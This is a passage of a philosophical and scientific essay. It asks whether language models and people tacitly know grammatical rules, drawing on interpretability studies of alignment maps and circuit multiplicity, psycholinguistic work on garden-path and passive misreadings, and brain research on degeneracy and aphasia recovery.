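All these measures assume that researchers can identify a state in the network that corresponds to the rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this can be far too easy. Before comparing a network with an algorithm, researchers usually re-describe its activations with an alignment map. In the filler-gap experiments, the map was linear, because it picked out a single direction. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can take any form, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, as long as five assumptions hold:

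- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The map can do this because it computes the algorithm's steps itself. If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's value at a given step, then set the layer's activations so that the network produces the algorithm's output. The match is therefore little evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

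Experiments confirmed the worry, even for networks that don't meet the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues compared Pythia models with a simple algorithm for a version of the "Mary" task. With a complex map, they reached near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy on a 410-million-parameter model, both before training and at every stage of it. Their maps also aligned the algorithm with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. A network with random parameters has no tacit knowledge, so the map alone can produce a near-perfect score.

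Philosophers of computation faced this problem much earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Many philosophers then concluded from "triviality arguments" that nearly anything would meet this condition. Allowing any mapping would also defeat Evans's purpose, because a mapping could treat the listiform speaker's ten separate entries for *a* as a single state.

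One reply is to restrict the map. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers typically regard it as too strong to assume that every variable in a neural network has its own neurons. Linear maps are a compromise. The proof doesn't cover them, and in the model of 410 million parameters their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely than the complex maps' accuracy did. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task too. There is also strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues conceded that they couldn't formally justify their inclination towards linear maps.

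Testing on new cases is a better safeguard, because the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, it failed on another. The directions for displaced phrases worked on new constructions but did poorly with new words and a new template.

Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and measure how much better the trained network scores. We can't judge from a score of 90 per cent how closely a network fits a rule unless we have that comparison and know what kind of map produced the score.

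### Several explanations of one network

Even if we settle on a kind of map and a strict test, several incompatible theories may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check the possible explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Like Quine's two grammars, these algorithms agree on every input.

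Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations. They also started with two algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

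This is a serious problem for Evans and Davies, who relied on causes to decide between theories that agree about every sentence. If the results of interventions fit several theories, we may have no fact that decides between them.

Méloux and colleagues considered the reply that we don't need a unique explanation. Two explanations may be good enough for predicting and controlling a network, just as physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions. This is reasonable for engineers, but it leaves open which theory a speaker knows.

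A stricter standard would help more. Davies's condition concerns the states that cause responses in the intact network, so a part that can compute XOR by itself qualifies only if it also does so when the rest of the network is working. This should exclude many of the 85 parts, but not the 159 matches, which came from interventions on the network itself. Méloux and colleagues suggested requiring an explanation to also account for the components it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

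XOR is also an unusually hard case, because it has only four input combinations, which give researchers few chances to tell theories apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, at least up to four. Language models have to do far more with their parameters. But the same researchers found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

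The problem is also less serious if the competing explanations differ only in where they locate a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits, which they think suggests that explanations aren't unique in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters either. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it examined were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case.

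If all the surviving explanations include a common factor for the five constructions and disagree only about which neurons make it up, we can credit the model with tacit knowledge of the rule. If some include one rule and others include three, there may be no fact about whether the model knows one rule or three, unless someone finds an intervention for which the two theories predict different results.

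## Good-enough comprehension in humans

People sometimes confidently give a sentence a meaning that its grammar rules out. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", many say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence means that she dressed herself. Psycholinguists call this good-enough processing, because readers settle for a shallow or partly wrong analysis that seems to make sense. If this happens often, a strict reading of Davies's condition might exclude people as well as language models.

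### Misreadings that survive correction

In the garden-path sentence about Anna, readers first take "the baby" as the object of "dressed", then reach "spit up", which is left without a subject. To recover, they have to make "the baby" the subject of "spit up" and stop treating it as the object of "dressed". Most researchers had assumed that readers either revise their interpretation completely or fail to understand the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested whether readers might give "the baby" its new role without removing the old one.

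Two groups of 16 students read sentences of this kind at their own pace and answered questions such as "Did Anna dress the baby?" One group also read versions with the clauses reversed ("The baby spit up on the bed while Anna dressed"), and the other also read versions with a comma after "dressed". Both changes remove the garden path. The table shows how often the students wrongly answered yes.

| Type of verb | Garden path, first group | Clauses reversed | Garden path, second group | Comma added |
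|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like "dress" | 65.6% | 12.5% | 57.3% | 11.5% |
| Like "write" | 75.0% | 49.0% | 71.9% | 41.7% |

With verbs like "write", readers can reasonably guess the object. If a letter falls off the table while Susan writes, she was probably writing that letter. This explains the many yes answers even without a garden path. "Anna dressed" doesn't allow such a guess, because without an object it means that she dressed herself. The gap of about 50 points in the first row is therefore good evidence that the initial misreading caused the wrong answers. Students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

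In another experiment, 24 students answered questions about both parts of such sentences. They were right about 90 per cent of the time on the main clause, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. But after garden-path sentences they also said 62 per cent of the time that the man had hunted the deer. Many readers had evidently found the right subject for "ran" but kept the same noun as the object of "hunted". They made this mistake more often when the noun came early, as in "the steak that was brown and juicy" (73 per cent), than when it came late, as in "the brown and juicy steak" (51 per cent). Christianson and colleagues suggested that the longer readers hold an interpretation, the harder it is to give up.

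They thought the reader never finishes building the correct structure. But a reader might also build it and fail to discard the old interpretation. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) used eye tracking to distinguish these possibilities in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes more recent research as favouring the second explanation, in which the old interpretation stays in memory. *Good enough processing*, a review of twenty years of work, reports that wrong interpretations also persisted in Japanese sentences that gave readers no grounds for inferring them.

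The difference affects how we apply Davies's condition. A reader who builds the correct structure has used the grammatical rules, even if an earlier misreading persists and determines the answer, but a reader who never builds it has not used them for that part of the sentence.

### Passives and the noun-verb-noun template

People also misunderstand sentences with no garden path, such as "The dog was bitten by the man." In a 2003 study, the psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira asked people to name who performed the action in such sentences. According to *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?*, they reversed the roles on around 25 per cent of trials and thought the dog had bitten the man. Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010) replicated the finding in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*.

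Two cues favour the mistake. The first noun in an English sentence usually names the one who acts, and dogs bite men more often than men bite dogs. In 2001, David Townsend and Thomas Bever had proposed an account of comprehension that explains how the word order could mislead people. As Francis (2007), in *The role of default constructions in the processing of mismatch*, describes it, the listener first matches the sentence to a template in which noun, verb and noun stand for agent, action and the one acted on. The template gives a preliminary interpretation before the full syntactic analysis is complete. For this sentence, the process would run as follows:

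1. The listener picks out "dog", "bitten" and "man" and matches them to the template, which gives the meaning that the dog bit the man.
2. The full analysis also takes in "was" and "by", which mark the sentence as passive, and gives the meaning that the man bit the dog.
3. If the two disagree, the listener has to abandon the preliminary interpretation. A listener who keeps it gives the wrong answer.

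This resembles Clark's rogue account of networks, in which one part of a system follows the rule and another sometimes overrides it. If the full analysis always takes place, the rules contribute to every response and the template is a surplus mechanism, which Davies's condition allows. But if people often stop at the template, they may understand "The dog bit the man" without using the rules at all. Correct answers to ordinary active sentences don't show which happens, because the template and the full analysis give the same answers.

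Implausible passives can show whether people use grammar, because general knowledge and the template that takes the first noun as the agent both favour the wrong answer. People were right on about three-quarters of the trials, so they must usually have relied on something else, probably the rule for passives. Even the template may require some knowledge of sentence structure. *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage* argues that a listener who mistakenly takes the first noun as the agent must still identify it as the subject of the verb.

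### Agreement with the wrong noun

People also make mistakes with agreement. In 1991, Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller studied speakers who produced sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", in which the verb agrees with the nearer noun. Parker and Konrad, in *Teasing apart encoding and retrieval interference in sentence comprehension*, describe the standard finding that readers have less trouble with "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than with "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both are ungrammatical.

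Wagers, Lau and Phillips (2009), in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*, found that a plural noun like "cabinets" makes a wrong verb easier to read but doesn't make a right verb harder. This is evidence against one explanation, that "cabinets" corrupts the reader's record of the subject, so that "the key" sometimes seems plural. If it did, "The key to the cabinets was rusty" should also be harder to read, because the verb would sometimes seem to clash with its subject.

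They argued that the error arises when readers search their memory. In one version of their proposal, the reader expects a singular verb after "the key" and searches memory only if the verb is plural, looking for a noun that is both the subject and plural. "Key" is the subject and "cabinets" is plural, so each meets one of the two criteria, and the reader sometimes retrieves "cabinets" and accepts the verb.

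On this account, readers represent the subject's number correctly, and the expectation based on it could be a common factor for agreement in all these sentences. The process that makes the mistake starts only after a verb violates that expectation. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* supports this account with the finding that readers who overlook a wrong verb seldom misunderstand the sentence. But other researchers have found that people do make mistakes when asked directly about the subject's number, so the question isn't settled.

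### Errors that depend on the question

People's errors on passive sentences may reflect the task more than how they understand the sentences. In 2018, Markus Bader and Michael Meng reported that people understood similar sentences accurately when given a different task. They argued that people understand the sentences correctly but make errors afterwards, when they have to use their interpretation to name the agent.

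Later experiments in German fit this view. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference*, asked yes/no questions about sentences with impossible meanings, such as a bone eating a dachshund. People rarely misinterpreted the passive sentences and did well on active sentences with the subject first. They did poorly on active sentences with the object first, an order that is grammatical but less common in German. In one experiment, 36 people answered only 53.9 per cent of the questions about object-first sentences correctly.

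The comparison with Ferreira's passives isn't perfect, because a man biting a dog is unusual while a bone eating a dachshund is impossible, and people may notice impossible meanings more easily. Still, if the same people can understand a passive well enough to answer a question about it but fail to name its agent, that failure alone can't show that they lack the rule.

### Misreading as rational inference

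Noisy-channel accounts explain some of these errors as sensible guesses about what the speaker meant. Speakers make slips and listeners mishear, so the words a listener receives may differ from those the speaker intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the calculation that the listener is supposed to approximate:

P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ₚ) ∝ P(*s*ₚ | *s*ᵢ) × P(*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ₚ is the sentence the listener perceives and *s*ᵢ is one the speaker may have intended. P(*s*ᵢ) is how likely anyone is to say *s*ᵢ, which depends on its meaning and grammar. P(*s*ₚ | *s*ᵢ) is the probability that *s*ᵢ would reach the listener as *s*ₚ. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener can compare candidates by multiplying the two probabilities for each.

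Suppose a plausible sentence has a prior probability of 0.1, an implausible one has 0.001, and a speaker or listener loses any given word 1 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. The table compares the two explanations for each sentence.

| Sentence perceived | Sentence that may have been intended | Score if the speaker meant what the listener perceived | Score if words were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
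| The mother gave the candle the daughter | The mother gave the candle *to* the daughter | 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| The ball kicked the girl | The ball *was* kicked *by* the girl | 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 |

In the first row, the two explanations are about equally good. In the second, two words would have to be missing, so the literal interpretation is far better. Edward Gibson and colleagues found this kind of difference in 2013. According to Bader and Meng, people answered questions about sentences like the one in the first row correctly only about half the time, but rarely misinterpreted implausible actives and passives.

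The German results extend the pattern. Swapping the articles "der" and "den", which differ by one letter, turns an impossible object-first sentence into a plausible one with the usual word order. The same swap in an impossible subject-first sentence gives a plausible meaning but the less common order, so listeners have less reason to make it. Misreadings of object-first sentences also became more common when fewer of the other sentences in the experiment were implausible, as expected if people use their experience to judge whether a strange meaning is intended.

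A similar inference could contribute to the garden-path errors, although Christianson and colleagues didn't test it. Adding the word "it" gives "While Anna dressed the baby it spit up on the bed", which means that Anna dressed the baby and the baby spat up. Many readers believe both of these things after reading the original sentence.

If a noisy-channel account is right, a wrong answer may be evidence that the listener used the rules of grammar. To compare the sentences the speaker might have intended, the listener has to know what each one literally means and how common its structure is. The account doesn't show that a single state supplies this knowledge for all sentences, but it removes one reason to think that the listener didn't use the rules.

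### Competence and performance

Defenders of tacit grammars can answer all these findings with Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge under limits of time, memory and attention. On this view, someone who misunderstands a passive still has the rule for passives but fails to apply it, much as someone who knows how to multiply can still get an answer wrong.

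The reply needs independent evidence, since it could otherwise explain away any error. If a speaker always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, we could still say that they knew the subject rule but always performed badly. If people do know the rule, they should make fewer errors when the limits are relaxed and more when the sentence is more demanding.

The results fit the second prediction. Readers made more mistakes when they had held the wrong interpretation for longer, and they did much better with "dress" sentences when a comma or a different clause order removed the garden path. This suggests that people know what "Anna dressed" means but have trouble applying this knowledge after misreading the sentence at first.

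The evidence that people recover with more time is weaker. Christianson and colleagues ran one experiment twice with different students. The first group saw the sentences word by word at a fixed speed, and the second read at their own pace. The control sentences gave the verb a different object, as in "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods".

| | Word by word | At the reader's own pace |
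|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after plausible garden-path sentences | 47.6% | 36.1% |
| Wrong answers after control sentences | 26.2% | 13.5% |
| Difference | 21.4 points | 22.6 points |

Students who set their own pace made fewer mistakes overall, but the garden path impaired their comprehension just as much. The extra time seems to have helped them remember the sentence or answer the question, rather than revise their interpretation. However, they were told not to reread the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show what people can do with unlimited time.

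The best evidence for an intact rule comes from asking people to correct sentences. In Bader and Meng's last experiment, participants answered a question about each implausible sentence and then edited it to make it plausible. For passives, 80 per cent of corrections swapped the two nouns and kept the passive form, for example changing "The dog was bitten by the man" to "The man was bitten by the dog". To do this reliably, a person has to know that the noun after "by" names the one who acts. Bader and Meng also describe work by Rachel Ryskin and colleagues in which people corrected nearly all the implausible sentences without being told which ones were implausible.

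These systematic judgements count strongly against the idea that people have only the noun-verb-noun template. But people may not use a rule when they read quickly, even if they can apply it when they stop to think. If a reader could have consulted a rule but didn't, the rule did not cause that reader's answer. The competence reply can therefore show that people have a rule without showing that the rule is the common factor in ordinary comprehension.

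It also doesn't apply equally to everyone. The studies of speakers with little schooling suggest that some people's trouble with passives may reflect lasting differences in what they have learned.

### The same questions for people and models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and language models the same garden-path sentences and questions. They used 228 sentences, including ones from the 2001 study, and varied the order of the clauses, whether the noun was a plausible object of the verb, and the type of verb. In "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", for example, the child is an implausible object of "hunted".

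Each participant read one sentence, word by word at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer one question. People answered 95.4 per cent of the simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0 per cent of the questions about the possible misreading. That figure includes sentences with the clauses reversed, and "yes" was scored as wrong even when the man may well have been hunting the deer, so it measures unwarranted inference as well as bad parsing. Plausibility affected people's answers more than clause order did.

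The models had access to the whole sentence. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78 per cent, and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters averaged 74. Like people, most models did worse when the sentence had a garden path and when the noun was a plausible object. Larger models also matched people more closely in which individual sentences were hard for them.

The errors also occurred in tasks other than answering yes/no questions. Amouyal and colleagues asked the models to split each sentence into two. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" should become "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models got more than 90 per cent right when there was no garden path, and all did worse when there was one. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog.

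The similarity has limits. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) compares how much a garden path slows people down with how improbable the word that reveals it is to a model. It cites an estimate that GPT-2's surprisal at the revealing words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version of one construction, which makes them roughly a sixteenth as probable. This predicts that people will slow down, but by much less than they do, and the same was true of every model tested. Revising an interpretation may take people extra time that next-word prediction doesn't capture.

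### Whether a model could have the same defence

A defender of language models could also blame their errors on performance. Like people, the models did well on sentences without garden paths, so they had some grasp of the grammar they seemed to violate. But it is harder to say what limit caused their errors. The models had the full sentence available and no time pressure, and asking them to reason step by step before answering made no significant difference.

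One possible limit is that a transformer's computation at "the deer" depends only on those words and earlier ones, so "ran" can't change it. Later positions have to make the correction, and the model may have too few layers left to do so or may not have learned how. This hypothesis is reasonable, but researchers would have to show that errors fall when they relax the limit.

Models can also provide evidence that people can't, because researchers can intervene on a model's grammatical features, as Hanna and Mueller did with garden-path sentences. If researchers found one state that always marked the right subject and another that sometimes outweighed it, they would have better evidence of intact competence than any set of human judgements provides. But they would have to look for these states while the model was answering questions, since Hanna and Mueller's results suggest that a model may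 not use the same features to answer questions as it does to predict the next word.

### How well people meet the condition

People do not clearly meet Davies's condition better than language models do. The strongest evidence for people comes from passives, where most answers are right even when word order and plausibility both favour the wrong answer, and where people can correct implausible sentences without changing their structure. The evidence from agreement is also promising, if Wagers and colleagues are right that readers keep an accurate record of the subject. The garden-path results are less favourable, because readers often combine two incompatible analyses and accept the result.

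These experiments also don't show that a single state is responsible when people succeed. Someone could answer every question about biting dogs correctly while using one mechanism for short passives and another for long ones. The experiments don't identify any state comparable to the agreement head in Pythia-1B, so the claim that people have such a state is an inference from their answers.

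## Degeneracy and redundancy in the human language network

Brain imaging and the effects of brain damage are more direct evidence than reading errors about the states behind people's answers. They suggest that brains, like language models, can often work without one of their parts. After a stroke, some people lose much of their ability to speak or understand, then recover part of it over several months, although the destroyed tissue doesn't grow back.

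### Several ways of doing one job

Biologists explain some recoveries of this kind by degeneracy, which *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different triplets of bases specify the same amino acid. Redundancy, in engineering, means having spare copies of the same part, such as a second pump.

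Unlike identical copies, different parts may do the same job in some cases and not in others. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (2021) gives the example of reading aloud. When a word has a regular spelling, a reader can either recognise the whole word or work out its sound from its letters, so either method can stand in for the other. With other words, the methods give different results:

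| Written word | Recognising the whole word | Working out the sound from the spelling |
|---|---|---|
| mint | Right | Right |
| yacht | Right | Wrong |
| blicket (invented) | No answer | Right |

One of the two methods works like a list and the other like a rule, but a researcher who tests only words like "mint" would think they were interchangeable.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use "redundancy" differently, to mean inefficiency. Being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, while using both hands when one would do is redundancy. They measure both quantities by an observer's beliefs about what caused an outcome:

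degeneracy = −Σ *Q*(*s*) log *Q*(*s*)

redundancy = Σ *Q*(*s*) log [*Q*(*s*) / *P*(*s*)]

*P*(*s*) is the probability the observer gives to cause *s* before seeing the outcome, and *Q*(*s*) is the probability afterwards. Suppose an observer expected the right hand with a probability of 0.9 but, after seeing the cup rise, thinks either hand is equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the degeneracy is 1 bit and the redundancy is about 0.74 bits. Davies's condition depends on how many states produce a response, which these quantities don't measure because they describe beliefs, not pieces of tissue.

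Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explained why degeneracy is hard to detect. If a healthy person uses two systems for a task and either would be enough, a scan shows both active but doesn't show that one would be enough. A patient who has lost only one of them may perform normally, so a study of that patient can miss the degeneracy too. Price and Friston recommended alternating between the two methods, scanning both healthy people and patients and comparing what each patient has lost with what still works. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach with GPT-2. They ablated the name mover heads, then searched the damaged model for backup heads.

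### What a pattern of loss can show

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* reports that degeneracy undermined researchers' hope of finding, for each ability, a brain area that was both necessary and sufficient, because there may be no such area. They had expected to identify necessary areas from the effects of damage and sufficient areas from scans.

Evans's evidence from loss faces a further problem. He expected a structured speaker who lost the state for *a* to lose ten sentences together. Neuropsychologists call this an association of impairments. Davies (2010) notes in *Double Dissociation* that they treat it as weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because one injury can destroy two separate mechanisms that are close together in the brain. A stroke can do this by cutting off the blood supply to a region, much as a failed nutrient supply destroyed whole rows of memory cells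 in Davies's imaginary speaker.

Neuropsychologists put more weight on double dissociations than on single ones. In a double dissociation, one patient fails at one task but not another, and a second patient shows the opposite pattern. The patient HM could repeat six digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. KF could recall only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. KF's case challenged the leading theory of the time, which held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

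Suppose that one patient could no longer understand gaps in questions but still understood them in relative clauses, and another patient had the reverse problem. The simplest explanation would be a separate mechanism for each construction, but Davies describes another possibility, in which both tasks use the same two mechanisms to different extents. In an invented case, one mechanism holds the filler in memory and the other finds the gap. Questions need 70 per cent of the memory mechanism's normal capacity and 30 per cent of the gap finder's, while relative clauses need the opposite. Damage that halves the memory mechanism's capacity then affects only questions, and damage that halves the gap finder's affects only relative clauses. Each mechanism is still a causal common factor, because both take part in understanding every sentence of either kind.

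*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* makes the same point by damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules. Davies is less pessimistic and thinks a double dissociation can support one theory over another, as long as we treat separate mechanisms as the best available explanation and not the only possible one. This seems right, and it applies equally to ablations in models.

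### Syntax across the language network

The language network is a group of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates it with a map that combines scans of 806 people. These areas respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words and don't respond to other structured material, such as music or mathematics.

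Many researchers have argued that one part of the network specialises in syntax. They disagree about where it is, but the usual candidates are areas in the left inferior frontal cortex. An influential 2011 study by Pallier and colleagues supported this idea. People read twelve-word sequences that ranged from unconnected words to a complete sentence. Some sequences replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words but kept the grammar, so that "higher and higher prices" might become "hisker and hisker cleeces". The left inferior frontal and posterior temporal areas responded more as the phrases got longer, and their responses looked the same for real and invented words, as expected of areas that dealt only with syntax.

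Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, repeated the study in English. The original had compared real and invented words in different groups of people, and had averaged their brain data even though the position of language areas varies from person to person. In the main new experiment, 40 people read both kinds of material, and a separate task located each person's language areas. The table compares the results with those expected from an area that handles only syntax.

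| Area | Stronger response to longer phrases of real words | Stronger response to longer phrases of invented words | Stronger response to real words overall | Phrase length matters more with real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only (prediction) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Posterior temporal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angular gyrus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All other language areas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

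No area fitted the prediction. In another experiment, most of the word groups were not complete phrases, but longer groups still produced stronger responses, so the effect doesn't depend on complete phrases.

The task that located the language areas compared sentences to invented words, which differ in both grammar and meaning, so it might have favoured areas that handle both. Shain and colleagues reply that an area devoted to syntax should also respond strongly to sentences. They also found that the inferior frontal area did not show the original pattern even when they used the older study's boundaries. This is good evidence that no area handles only syntax.

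The 2024 study is weaker evidence against specialisation of any kind. The posterior temporal area came close to being specialised, since the words' combined meaning made no detectable difference to its response to longer phrases. EvLab, the laboratory of Evelina Fedorenko, a senior author of the study, says on its website, in *The internal architecture of language*, that this area appears to process words and build syntactic structure but not to combine meanings.

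Specialised groups of neurons could also lie side by side within an area, where a scan would blur them together. *Syntactic and semantic specialization in 9- to 10-year-old children* (2024) compared fine-grained patterns of activity instead of overall strength. In three left-hemisphere areas, the patterns for two sets of syntactic material resembled each other more than they resembled the patterns for semantic material. The paper also cites recordings from inside the skull by Murphy and colleagues, in which neighbouring sites in the posterior temporal lobe responded to either word meaning or phrase structure, but not both. OECS states that there is no evidence yet for syntactic selectivity at this scale, but these recordings would count against that claim if others can replicate them.

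An area might also respond to difficult syntax because it helps with difficult processing in general. In *Syntactic processing engages the semantic control network*, Chang, Jefferies and Jackson (2026) combined earlier imaging studies and found that demanding syntax engages the inferior frontal and posterior temporal areas that also respond when people have to work harder on meaning.

Knowing whether the brain has areas specialised for syntax wouldn't settle whether people meet Davies's condition. The state for displaced phrases could lie in tissue that also processes word meanings, and an area devoted to syntax could contain separate mechanisms for questions and relative clauses.

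Widespread sensitivity could come from one mechanism that extends over all the areas, with each contributing something the others don't, so it doesn't show that the areas are spare copies of each other. OECS reports that damage to any part of the network causes similar problems with understanding syntax. That fits one shared mechanism better than a set of copies, since losing one copy should do little harm.

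### Recovery from aphasia

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, affects at least a third of people who have a stroke. Stefaniak, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2019), in *The neural and neurocomputational bases of recovery from post-stroke aphasia*, proposed that existing theories of recovery are versions of two ideas. One is degeneracy, in which areas that a healthy person doesn't use for language take it over. The other is variable neurodisplacement, in which areas that already help with language normally run below capacity to save energy and become more active when needed.

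If neurodisplacement is right, the areas that compensate after a stroke should also become more active when a healthy person does a harder language task, whereas if takeover is right, they should stay inactive. The takeover idea also has to explain how unused language circuits could survive for decades without the brain putting them to other uses. Backup heads in models raise a similar question about why training would preserve them.

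Stefaniak, Alyahya and Lambon Ralph tested these predictions in *Language networks in aphasia and health* (2021) by combining scans of about 1,000 people. Two areas in the right hemisphere, in the insula and the inferior frontal gyrus, were more often active during language tasks in people with aphasia than in healthy people. The same areas were more active when healthy people did harder language tasks, which supports the idea of spare capacity.

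It is less clear that this spare capacity has anything to do with grammar. The two areas overlap with the Multiple Demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, and OECS reports that this network shows little or no sensitivity to syntactic complexity in healthy people. Patients may be concentrating harder rather than using a second mechanism for syntax. The 2021 analysis also found that several undamaged areas were less often active in people with aphasia, so an injury can weaken distant parts of the brain as well as make others work harder.

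Different abilities also recover separately. Stefaniak, Geranmayeh and Lambon Ralph (2022), in *The multidimensional nature of aphasia recovery post-stroke*, scanned and tested patients about two weeks and four months after a stroke. Their test scores reflected three largely independent abilities: fluency, the handling of speech sounds, and a mixture of word meaning and general reasoning. How much a patient improved in one didn't predict improvement in the others. Overlapping parts of one frontal area were more active in patients whose fluency improved, but less active in patients who improved in the other two abilities. None of the three abilities was syntax, so the study can't show whether grammar recovers as a unit.

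Group averages may hide much of what happens in recovery after a stroke. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood Through Longitudinal Studies of Individuals* (2025) found that studies averaging over groups contradict one another, and argues that this is inevitable because patients have different injuries. Damage to the posterior temporal area also seems harder to make up for than damage elsewhere. OECS cites a 2023 study by Wilson and colleagues in which it led to longer-lasting problems. This area's responses came closest to those of a syntax specialist, so it may do something that other tissue can't easily replace.

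### Lesions compared with ablations

Ablating a head and having a stroke both remove part of a system, but they provide different evidence.

| | Stroke | Ablation in a model |
|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied | A component that researchers choose |
| When researchers test the effects | Days to years later | In the same computation |
| What can change in between | Connections, habits and strategies | Activations only, as the parameters stay fixed |
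| What researchers compare it with | Usually other people | The same model before the ablation |
| Inserting activity from another sentence | Impossible | Routine |

The delay before recovery matters most when comparing stroke patients with ablated models. A model that recovers from an ablation by self-repair has learned nothing, so whatever compensates was already in the model. A patient who speaks well six months after a stroke may have relearned the skill in the surviving tissue. The state that now produces the patient's answers may not have existed before the stroke, and Davies's condition concerns the states a speaker has at the time. Ablating a component and then retraining the model would be a closer comparison with recovery. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) did this on a small scale,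 using a network whose two halves stood for the two sides of the brain. Only damage to the left half impaired the network's speech, but both halves could contribute to relearning.

Lesions are also less precise. An injury that destroys a whole area may remove the mechanism for agreement along with dozens of others, so the patient's errors reveal little about any one of them. And because researchers rarely have scans or language tests from before the stroke, they have to assume that the patient's language system used to be like other people's. Davies lists this among the assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology, and there is reason to doubt it. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) describes healthy people with normal language whose brains divide language processing between the two hemispheres in many different ways. Korean speakers may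 also not all have the same grammar.

The lack of interchange interventions is the most serious gap. Researchers can see which abilities people lose and test how people revise their understanding when they hear new evidence, but they can't change one piece of information in the brain and see which sentences it affects.

### Whether people and models are in the same position

A defender of language models could argue that if overlapping mechanisms rule out tacit knowledge, people lack it too. Critics deny that a model knows a rule when several components handle it, but several areas of the brain respond to syntax, and some people recover language after losing one of them.

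The argument is right about what overlap fails to show, but it draws conclusions about mechanisms too quickly from evidence about brain tissue. Two areas might carry out the same processing step, in which case they would count as one common factor at the level Davies cared about. Or they might work like the two ways of reading aloud, which give the same pronunciation for "mint" but different ones for "yacht", in which case no single mechanism would cover the whole rule. Scans and lesions have not shown which is true of grammar, so degeneracy in the brain neither supports nor refutes the claim that people tacitly know grammatical rules.

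The same reasoning applies to language models. Finding two attention heads that handle agreement is no more a reason to deny that a model knows the rule than finding two active brain areas is a reason to deny that a person knows it. A critic who credits people with a rule because they use it correctly, but credits a model only if a single circuit implements the rule, needs to justify the different standards.

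A child learns grammar from far less language than most models do, so a large stock of memorised phrases and narrow shortcuts less plausibly explains the child's success. This gives us some reason to expect more unified mechanisms in people than in models, though it doesn't show that people have them. The argument is weaker when the comparison is with small models that researchers train on about as many words as a child might hear.

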